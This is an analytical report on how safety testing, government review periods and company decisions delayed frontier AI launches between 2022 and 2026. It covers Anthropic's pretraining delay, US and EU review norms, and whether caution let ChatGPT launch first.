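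Delaying the start of pretraining by six weeks may delay the launch by more or less than that. If Anthropic does everything afterwards at the usual speed, the model will come out six weeks later than planned. The launch delay could be shorter if better preparation reduces the repairs needed at the end, since Anthropic is using part of the time to improve its pretraining data and the exercises it uses for reinforcement learning. It could also be longer, because some teams will have fewer people when training starts. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models. Amodei also wrote that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

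The six weeks were for repairs, broadly defined, to Anthropic's own systems, and were not prompted by a test result. Amodei wrote that they were also not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Mathur reports that Anthropic was setting up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft, and was replacing software from other companies with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

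Of the three measures, only the pause in general releases directly holds up launches to the public, and Anthropic gave the fewest details about it. Amodei didn't name the models or their planned dates. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule". Either the pause began after 9 November or it never covered those models. The blogger also objects that Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough. That is true, as it is for almost every other hold by a developer, and it makes the length of the pause hard to predict. But Anthropic's sole control doesn't mean that nothing was held back, and a company that had just gone public had reason to be careful about inventing delays.

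### Days for tests, weeks for repairs

These cases suggest that running safety tests takes days, while acting on the results takes weeks or ends the launch. In four of the five holds, developers seem to have spent most of the delay strengthening safeguards, retraining the model or keeping access restricted. But nobody has published how long the decisive tests of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra took. The estimate of days comes from the testing windows of other models and from the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, which covered a different danger from the one that led to the hold.

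There is still good reason to expect the pattern, because developers can start repairs before they have a definite answer. OpenAI began strengthening its protections when it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the critical level. Acting on that kind of uncertainty shortens testing and starts repairs sooner. A developer that insisted on proof would test for longer, and might then find that it needed no repairs.

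Building safeguards and testing them also overlap more than the pattern implies. Engineers build a filter, testers break it, engineers change it, and testers try again. The thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5's safeguards could count as either, and if they count as testing, testing took weeks.

The hold on gpt-oss is a counterexample, since the tests themselves took about three weeks. It may remain unusual, because most frontier models can't be downloaded and their developers can keep fixing them after launch.

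Claude Opus 4 is a different kind of counterexample, because testing produced a serious finding but Anthropic announced no delay. The company released the model on 22 May 2025, after its testers had found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise "something like COVID". In response to the finding, Anthropic launched the model with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It may have delayed the release without saying so, but if it didn't, it had most likely prepared the protections in advance.

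Anthropic also avoided a possible delay by changing its rules. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says the company promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4. The policy in force when Opus 4 launched listed the abilities that would require ASL-4 but didn't include the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Under the original promise, Anthropic would have had to finish the definition and tests before releasing Opus 4, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

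Bad results don't always lead to a hold, either. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could check the repaired cyber safeguards. The institute later reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. This became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release. It isn't clear when OpenAI learned of the result.

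Announced holds also make repairs look slower than they usually are, because a company has no reason to issue a statement about a fault it fixes within a few days. In a hypothetical set of 20 launches, 15 need repairs of 3 days and 5 need repairs of 40 days. If companies announce only the long repairs, the announced average is 40 days, but the average over all 20 launches is (15 × 3 + 5 × 40) / 20, or about 12 days.

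## Waiting periods that governments and codes ask for

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how long outside testers get before a launch, but governments and standards groups now suggest periods too. The two best-known suggestions are almost the same length. President Trump has invited US developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk (the risk of harm on a very large scale). Any 30 consecutive days include 20 to 22 working days.

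But the American figure is the maximum time for a government review, and the European one is the minimum time for an evaluation, so a three-day review and a three-month evaluation would both comply.

| Norm | Legal force | Length | When the time runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Up to 30 calendar days | Before "trusted partners" get the model |
| Agreements with CAISI, the US testing centre | Voluntary, not legally binding | No announced length | Before and after release |
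| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | At least 20 working days, or 28 calendar days | While evaluators do their work |
| AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations | None | Similar to the EU code | While evaluators do their work |

### The order of 2 June 2026

Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), American developers of "covered frontier models" can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

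People often shorten this to 30 days before public release, as the law firm Taft does in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The wording allows a longer wait, because the public may get the model later than the partners do. If partners got the model after a 30-day government review and the public got it three weeks later, public release would come 51 days after the review began. But developers can also approach the government about models "under development", so part of the review can overlap with product work.

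The administration had considered something stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites reports in early May that the administration might make review before release mandatory. A later draft was voluntary but, as Taft notes, gave the government 90 days. Some companies reportedly wanted 14. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Ninety days is 64 or 65 working days, more time than outside red-teamers had with GPT-4o before its launch.

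The order has little legal force. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers keep control over when they release. Trump probably couldn't have required permits. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he would have needed authority from Congress and that the courts would have stopped him quickly without it. Another law firm, Skadden, still advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to work out whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

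Government testers had access to unreleased models long before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding and as covering access before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments. Developers also hand over versions with reduced safeguards, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

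The order covers hacking, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, so one model may go through both reviews.

### Twenty working days on the calendar

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but developers who follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. That gives the 20 days more weight than a recommendation, though the wording "appropriate for most evaluations" allows for shorter periods. AEF-1 is not backed by law and applies only when a developer accepts it.

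Few launches have met this norm. None of the testing windows with known dates for o1 and later models reached 20 working days. METR came closest, with about 15 working days for GPT-5. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended time. The only clear exception is Grok 4, for which xAI reported a period of more than five weeks.

How much delay the norm would cause depends on how much other work the developer has left. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched it a week later. Twenty working days would have ended on Friday 17 October, and a launch on the next Monday, 20 October, would have been 21 days later than the actual one. The norm would have caused all 21 days of delay, because Anthropic must have finished its other work by 29 September.

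GPT-5.5 would have been delayed much less. SecureBio's access began on Thursday 2 April 2026 and also lasted about a week, but OpenAI didn't launch the model until 23 April. Ignoring Easter, 20 working days would have ended on Wednesday 29 April, so the model could have launched on 30 April, 7 days late. If OpenAI's other work had lasted until 30 April, the longer test would not have delayed the launch.

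| Model | Testers got access | 20 working days end | Actual launch | Launch under the norm | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 17 October | 29 September | 20 October | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 29 April | 23 April | 30 April | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, if other work had lasted a week longer | 2 April 2026 | 29 April | 30 April | 30 April | 0 |

Anthropic could have avoided the 21 days by giving UK AISI an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September.

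### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, before the new framework was ready, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman says the company had been planning an "open access launch" for that day. Outsiders rarely get such good evidence of P, the day when everything else was ready.

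The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told staff the government was approving access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the broader release.

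The government's request therefore delayed the public launch by at least 12 days. OpenAI had been willing to launch on 26 June without the further "rigorous testing" it said it would do during the preview, so that testing can't have been its reason for waiting. In TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman calls extensive safety tests "not a bad idea" but objects to the government "picking the customers".

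These 12 days also came after the first partners had received the model, and the order sets no time limit for that stage. A developer that plans only for the order's 30 days could still face an unexpected wait like this.

### The unpublished framework and Astra's review

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret and that companies didn't have to disclose whether they took part or what the tests found. The White House still hadn't published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers.

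The best-known review since then is that of GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports Altman saying that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and that it was productive. He gave no dates. OpenAI began rolling out Astra 27 days after its warning about the model, which would have left room for nearly the full 30 days. But OpenAI was strengthening its protections during those weeks, so the review may have added no delay. Outsiders can learn very little from Altman calling the process productive, because he will need the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

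Keeping the review framework secret may add to delays. A company that doesn't know whether its model is covered has to reserve 30 days in case it is, while one that has read the framework can start early and let the review overlap with other work. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

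### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

Critics with very different politics have called the arrangement a licensing system. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). He added that nobody knew the requirements, including the administration itself. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June were an implicit threat to every other developer. (Conner wrote that article too, so it and his October piece aren't independent.)

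*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a more explicit threat. Emil Michael, vice chair of the task force Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy, has said the government would likely use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

The administration can reply that the order explicitly rules out licensing and that the dispute with Anthropic was an exception. An official quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's experience suggests that a review doesn't protect a company from later action. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had worked with the government to find security flaws in Fable, and that officials raised no objection when the company announced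 the planned release.

I think the critics are right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI had the legal right to launch on 26 June but waited for permission anyway. Courts might well strike down a formal permit system, but a lawsuit would be little use against a 12-day wait, or even Fable's 19-day one, because the wait would probably end before a judge ruled. It is much less clear that every launch now needs approval. Astra may have passed its review with no delay to its launch.

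The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period before an order takes effect, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders unless the government brings new evidence. It also proposes making CAISI the main evaluator instead of the intelligence agencies. It warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if they fear that doing so could get a model banned.

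### American agencies first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official said in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

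Testing could take much longer if the US and UK test one after the other instead of in parallel. If the US took its full 30 days and the UK then took 20 working days, testing would take about 58 days, compared with 30 in parallel.

Anthropic did not delay the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1 for a British test. It released the model to approved American organisations on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time the institute had missed the tests before an Anthropic release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model.

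De Zoete also wrote that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the "US first" policy was less uniform than the official suggested, or the US agencies were sometimes quick and had already finished testing the model.

The UK has since regained access. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He didn't say whether British tests now run alongside the American ones or after them.

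The American centre has changed its name to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it had no permanent head and had published no assessments since August, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a report on the aggregator Head Topics. If that is right, outsiders have even less information for working out when the government's tests took place.

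The newer American commitments don't seem to include a waiting period. Six companies promised audits and internal controls in the White House accord of 29 September, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these deadlines but no minimum testing time.

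### Arguments for and against longer waits

The best reason for a longer window is that some tests take more than a week, especially when several testers share a capped connection. Apollo Research decided not to attempt an assessment of Opus 4.6, and might have completed one with more time.

A fixed minimum would also stop a company from setting its launch date first and giving testers whatever days are left. A voluntary maximum like the one in the American order doesn't prevent this, since a company could give testers two days and stay within the limit.

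However, extra days can achieve only so much. Lack of access to the model's internal reasoning seems to have limited METR's testing of o3 more than lack of time did. The 15 working days that the EU norm would have added to a one-week test may be less useful than one more kind of access.

Longer waits also have a downside even when the tests find nothing, as the 21 days for Sonnet 4.5 show. The consultancy Stratfor warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The risk depends on how many days a review adds.

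Results are also more likely to become outdated during a four-week test than during a one-week test, because the developer has more time to change the model. If the 20 working days start again each time the developer retrains the model to fix a fault, two rounds of repair would mean three full tests, and testing alone would take 12 weeks. A sensible rule would let testers check only the repair and whatever it might have affected, which could take days rather than weeks, but someone would have to decide how large a change needs a new full test.

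Some researchers prefer to test models during training, so that less testing has to happen just before launch. OpenAI moved toward this in November 2026, when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs, while METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have access to some unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. In October, American agencies published voluntary advice on AI agents that get out of control during training or tests, including advice to assess the risks before a training run starts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

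Some testing would still have to wait for the finished model, but testers who already know the model and have their tools connected should need fewer days at the end.

Writers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, object to long waits for a different reason. They warn that delaying public releases widens the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can see. If a company keeps using a finished model and training its successor during a 30-day review, the public will be 30 days further behind. Outsiders would know less about what AI can do, while the company could use the model to speed up its own research.

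This objection applies to waits that only hold back the public, such as the American order, which puts no limit on internal use during the 30 days. Anthropic's rule, by contrast, makes the company wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research, which narrows the gap if the public release doesn't have to wait as well.

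## Whether caution in 2022 let ChatGPT launch first

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic already had a working chatbot, Claude, but didn't release it until 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out. People who think caution keeps companies from launching first often cite this case, and Dario Amodei has encouraged this view. Google is the other company that might have launched first, because it had demonstrated its chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but still hadn't opened it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared.

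Both companies held back a chatbot, but it is much less clear that either was waiting for tests to finish.

### How Anthropic's people explain the wait

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's launch, that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

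The best-known version is Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, published in TIME the following year. According to Perrigo, Anthropic finished training a model in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei was worried about the consequences of releasing it, so he decided to continue internal safety testing instead, and ChatGPT came out "some three months later". Perrigo also gives a different motive, that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei told him that he suspected the decision had been right, but that it wasn't "totally clear-cut".

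Tom Brown, another co-founder, has given a more practical reason. According to Summify's summary of an interview with him, Claude existed as a Slack bot in mid-2022. Anthropic held it back partly because it was unsure how the bot would affect society, and partly because it hadn't built enough of the infrastructure needed to serve the public. A summary can shift a speaker's emphasis, so this is weaker evidence than a transcript.

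In February 2026 Amodei told the story again on Nikhil Kamath's podcast. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. NDTV quotes him saying that the world "gained a few months" from the decision and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He doesn't mention tests in the quoted passages.

The dates in these accounts differ by a few months, possibly because they refer to different stages of the work. Anthropic may have finished pretraining in spring, had a bot that staff could talk to by midyear, and completed a better version in late summer. Or people may remember the date differently.

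### Testing and declining to race

The accounts mix waiting to finish safety tests with waiting for a rival to launch first, and only the former is a testing delay. Suppose Anthropic had finished all its tests and product work on 1 September 2022, then waited for a rival to launch on 30 November. S and P would both be 1 September, so the testing delay would be zero. Claude would still have gone unreleased for 90 days, and faster testing would not have shortened that wait.

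Neither of Anthropic's explanations for ending its wait depends on a test result, which suggests that unfinished tests were not the reason for it. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic connected the release to the shrinking gap between Claude and public systems. On the podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic waited until "someone else did" release a chatbot, and then felt it could release its own because the race had started anyway. If unfinished tests had been the obstacle, Anthropic could have launched once they were done, whatever OpenAI did.

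An outsider who discussed strategy with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, later recalled much the same policy, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but let others release theirs first. This is only one person's recollection, and some Anthropic employees have denied that the company ever made such a commitment. Still, it suggests that Amodei didn't invent the motive after seeing ChatGPT's success. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, also wrote in a 2023 paper with co-authors that Anthropic delayed until another company had released a similarly capable product. They treated the delay as a sacrifice that showed Anthropic's restraint.

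Amodei could fairly argue that declining to race is a safety measure. A race leaves every developer less time for testing and repair, so delaying it by a few months may be worth more than another round of red-teaming. Even so, those months aren't testing time. A company that wanted to reduce this kind of delay would need an agreement with its rivals, and hiring more testers wouldn't help.

Anthropic surely did some testing. Perrigo reports that it did, and a company founded to study AI safety is unlikely to have skipped testing its first chatbot. But Anthropic hasn't published which tests it ran, when they ended, or what problem, if any, delayed a release.

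As with GPT-4, some of Anthropic's safety research may also have improved the product and made it easier to sell. In December 2022 Anthropic published its work on Constitutional AI, a way of training a model with a written list of principles. The model answers a request, checks whether its answer follows the relevant principles, and rewrites it if it doesn't. Anthropic then trains the model to give the improved answer straight away. Co-founder Benjamin Mann says in the podcast interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that customers value the method because they can read the principles and decide whether to trust the model.

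### Whether Anthropic could have launched in 2022

Nearly all the evidence about Anthropic's motives comes from founders who own part of the company and have benefited from the story that it held back a world-changing product. Perrigo writes that many people in the AI safety community saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and fame. The story is also more flattering than saying that the company had not yet built such a product.

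People on OpenAI's side confirm that Anthropic was working on a chatbot in 2022, but they can't say whether it was ready for customers.

There are several reasons to doubt that caution let ChatGPT launch first. Mann says in his podcast interview that he set up Anthropic's first product team and had to persuade his colleagues that the company should offer a product as well as do research. He gives no date, but Anthropic evidently saw itself as a research company for some time. According to InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, a summary of an interview with Brown, the company focused early on building training infrastructure and obtaining computing capacity, and hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT's success showed what they could achieve. If that is right, part of the hesitation was commercial, because nobody, including Anthropic, knew how many people wanted a chatbot.

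Serving a chatbot to the public also takes many more chips than letting 50 colleagues use it. OpenAI could rely on Microsoft's data centres for this, but Anthropic had no comparable partner in 2022. It did have Mann, who knew the work because he had helped move GPT-3 to Microsoft's systems before he left OpenAI.

Money was probably less of an obstacle. Louzon describes 2021 and 2022 as a pure research phase for Anthropic and lists funding rounds of $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million a year later. That would have paid for a modest public trial, though perhaps not for one that drew millions of users within weeks.

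The best evidence that Anthropic didn't have a finished public product in the summer of 2022 is how slowly it released Claude after ChatGPT launched on 30 November. OpenAI had already started the race, so Anthropic no longer had to fear starting it, yet it took another 104 days to launch, during which it tested Claude with a few partner companies. Even in March it offered Claude mainly to businesses and developers, who had to request access, and it didn't open its own chat website to consumers until July 2023. Anthropic might reply that it hadn't built the product in 2022 because it had already decided not to release one. In that case, the decision also delayed P, and the missing product is no evidence that Anthropic couldn't have launched.

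### Whether OpenAI hurried because of Claude

Keeping Claude private may have failed to prevent the race because OpenAI heard about the chatbot. The most detailed account is Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail republished in full. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Sam Altman then told employees to prepare a competing product as fast as possible. One recalled the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Until then, some employees had been working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman had separately been building a chat interface. OpenAI had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

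The sources are anonymous and spoke more than three years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman didn't respond to questions.

However, earlier reporting supports most of the story. In February 2023 the New York Times described the same sudden order in mid-November. It cited people with knowledge of OpenAI who said that some executives feared rival companies would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which reprints the beginning of an article written for ChatGPT's third anniversary, also mentions that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. Some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product. According to the article, Altman also wanted to see how ordinary people would use the company's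 AI.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" internally and told staff not to present it as a product launch. A quiet preview was probably the only kind of launch OpenAI could manage in two weeks, and it would still have come before Claude. Playing down the release is therefore compatible with rushing it to win a race, if a little odd.

Fear of competition therefore likely sped up ChatGPT's release, and it is fairly likely that Anthropic was the competitor OpenAI had most in mind. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic was about to launch. OpenAI acted on a rumour that was misleading by Anthropic's own account, since Anthropic was waiting for someone else to go first.

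OpenAI could move so quickly because it had most of the parts already. In its launch post it wrote that ChatGPT was based on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. The model underneath ChatGPT was thus about as old as the first Claude. Both companies left something like eight months between training and the end of November, and OpenAI has never claimed that it spent those months holding a chatbot back for safety. (GPT-4, the stronger model, was still in post-training.)

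The rumour also complicates Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months. Waiting did gain time compared with a September launch by Anthropic, which would have started the race about two and a half months earlier. But if nobody at OpenAI had heard of Claude, and OpenAI had kept to the idea of a March launch, the race would have started about three and a half months later than it did. Anthropic may therefore have delayed the race by waiting, even though its research, or gossip about it, brought the start forward.

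### Google's LaMDA

Google was better placed than Anthropic to launch first. It could have served a chatbot to many millions of people from its own data centres, and it had shown LaMDA at its developer conference on 18 May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. From August 2022 it let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app limited them to a few set exercises, such as a conversation about dogs, so it was closer to a restricted release than a public launch.

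In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT launched, Google's researchers reported that further training had made LaMDA's answers safer and better supported by sources, but that the model remained below human level on both. Google already had test results it could act on, so the time needed to find out whether the model had faults wasn't the main thing that held LaMDA back after that.

According to news reports at the time, Google held back mainly to protect its reputation. CNBC reported in December 2022 that employees had asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, answered that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively. People rely on Google's search engine for facts, and both ChatGPT and Google's own LaMDA made things up. A start-up could apologise for invented answers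 and call its product a preview, but Google would have risked people's trust in search, its main business.

Safety was also a factor. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly refused to let two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, release the chatbot to the public, saying at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left Google in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

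A third consideration was Google's income. Most of it came from advertising, much of which appeared next to search results. A chatbot that gives one written answer leaves less room for adverts than an ordinary search and costs more to run. Executives had little reason to stress this in public, so it is hard to judge from their statements how much it mattered.

Once ChatGPT was out, Google's standards held back its own chatbot only briefly. On 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google opened Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, to users in the United States and Britain. Bard still invented facts. Google may have used some of that time for repairs, but the main change since the previous autumn was that having no chatbot had become a bigger disadvantage.

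### The months lost, and the share of testing

Amodei has put the delay to Claude at roughly six months. That fits Perrigo's dates, since 195 days passed between the end of August 2022 and Claude's launch. But 104 of those days came after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't explain why ChatGPT launched first. Only the delay before ChatGPT's launch could explain that, and it lasted 91 days, or about six months if Claude was already good enough at the end of spring.

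Whether Anthropic would have used those months to get ahead depends on how long it needed to turn a trained model into a product. The only evidence is the 104 days between ChatGPT's launch and Claude's. The table shows when Claude would have launched if Anthropic had decided earlier to release it and then taken the same 104 days.

| Anthropic decides to launch | Claude comes out | Compared with ChatGPT |
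|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2022 | 13 September 2022 | 78 days earlier |
| 18 August 2022 | 30 November 2022 | Same day |
| 31 August 2022 | 13 December 2022 | 13 days later |

If Anthropic had decided at the end of August to release Claude, the date Perrigo's account suggests, Claude would still have launched after ChatGPT. Anthropic might have moved faster than this if it had thought a rival was close, as OpenAI was. It might also have moved more slowly, because in the summer of 2022 it had less experience with customers and no ChatGPT to copy. OpenAI could have responded to an Anthropic announcement within about two weeks, so any lead Anthropic had might have been very short.

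Caution probably changed the order of the launches, but by a smaller margin than people tend to assume. Anthropic could have launched up to two or three months before ChatGPT if it had started early enough. Anthropic has published no dates for its tests, so testing could account for anything from none of that time to nearly all of it. A small share is more likely, because a rival's launch was enough to end Anthropic's wait.

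Google is the clearer case of a company that missed a chance to launch first. It had the model, the servers and the users, and even a cautious public trial of LaMDA in early 2022 would have come many months before ChatGPT. Testing seems to explain very little of Google's delay.

Launching first may also have mattered less than Amodei implied in his remark about the consumer market. Before ChatGPT came out, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and Character.AI opened a trial version of its own in September. Neither set off a comparable rush.

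## Whether delays since 2023 changed the order of launches

A delay costs a company its place only if a rival launches in the meantime. To test this for a given launch, one needs the day the model could have shipped without the safety work, the day it did ship, and the day a rival shipped a comparable model. The delay changed the order if

day it could have shipped ≤ rival's launch < actual launch

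Suppose a product was ready on 20 May but testing delayed its launch until 26 May. A rival that launched on 23 May got ahead because of the delay. A rival that launched on 19 May would have been ahead anyway, and one that launched on 27 May still launched later.

Whether a delay changed the order of launches can depend on whether "shipped" means a restricted release or a general one. It also depends on which rival models count as comparable. This section compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In the cases below, a rival with an ECI score counts as comparable if it scores higher than the delayed model or at most two points lower. The two-point margin is arbitrary, but most scores are uncertain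 by at least that much.

| Delayed model | Could have shipped | General release | Nearest rival | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mid-September 2022 at the earliest | 14 March 2023 | None until February 2024 | Almost certainly not |
| gpt-oss | 14 to 18 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | Two Qwen3 models, 25 July | Yes, fairly surely |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Unknown for both | 5 February 2026 for both | Each other | Unknown |
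| Claude Mythos Preview | Perhaps 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | Probably, but not if a restricted release counts |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, 30 June | Not for the strongest version |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, probably August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Probably, by two days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | None by 30 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | Yes, if OpenAI would have kept to its plan |

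### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 had the longest gap between training and release of any model in the table, but the delay almost certainly didn't make OpenAI lose its place in the launch order. No rival released a comparable model between September 2022 and March 2023. The highest-scoring rival model from that period, Meta's LLaMA-65B, came out in February 2023 and scored more than 16 points below GPT-4. Anthropic's first Claude wasn't comparable either, though it launched on the same day as GPT-4 and a one-day delay could have decided which came first. Even Claude 2, released four months later, scored almost seven points below GPT-4.

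Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. OpenAI could have delayed GPT-4 by the further six months it had asked its forecasters about and still taken the lead, because the best rival model by mid-September 2023, Claude Instant, was about five points behind GPT-4.

The result is the same if "shipped" includes the Bing preview of 7 February, because an earlier release only shortens the period in which a rival could have got ahead. The main gap in the evidence is that the index has no public scores for models from before 2023, though Epoch thinks it unlikely that any of them had held a long lead.

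### OpenAI's downloadable model

On 12 July 2025, OpenAI postponed the launch of gpt-oss for safety testing. Kimi K2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 11 or 12 July. The two had nearly the same capability score, 140.6 for Kimi K2 and 140.7 for the larger version of gpt-oss. The postponement did not change which launched first, because gpt-oss had been planned for the week of 14 July, after Kimi K2's release. OpenAI could have launched first only by keeping to its original June date, which it had given up for reasons unrelated to safety.

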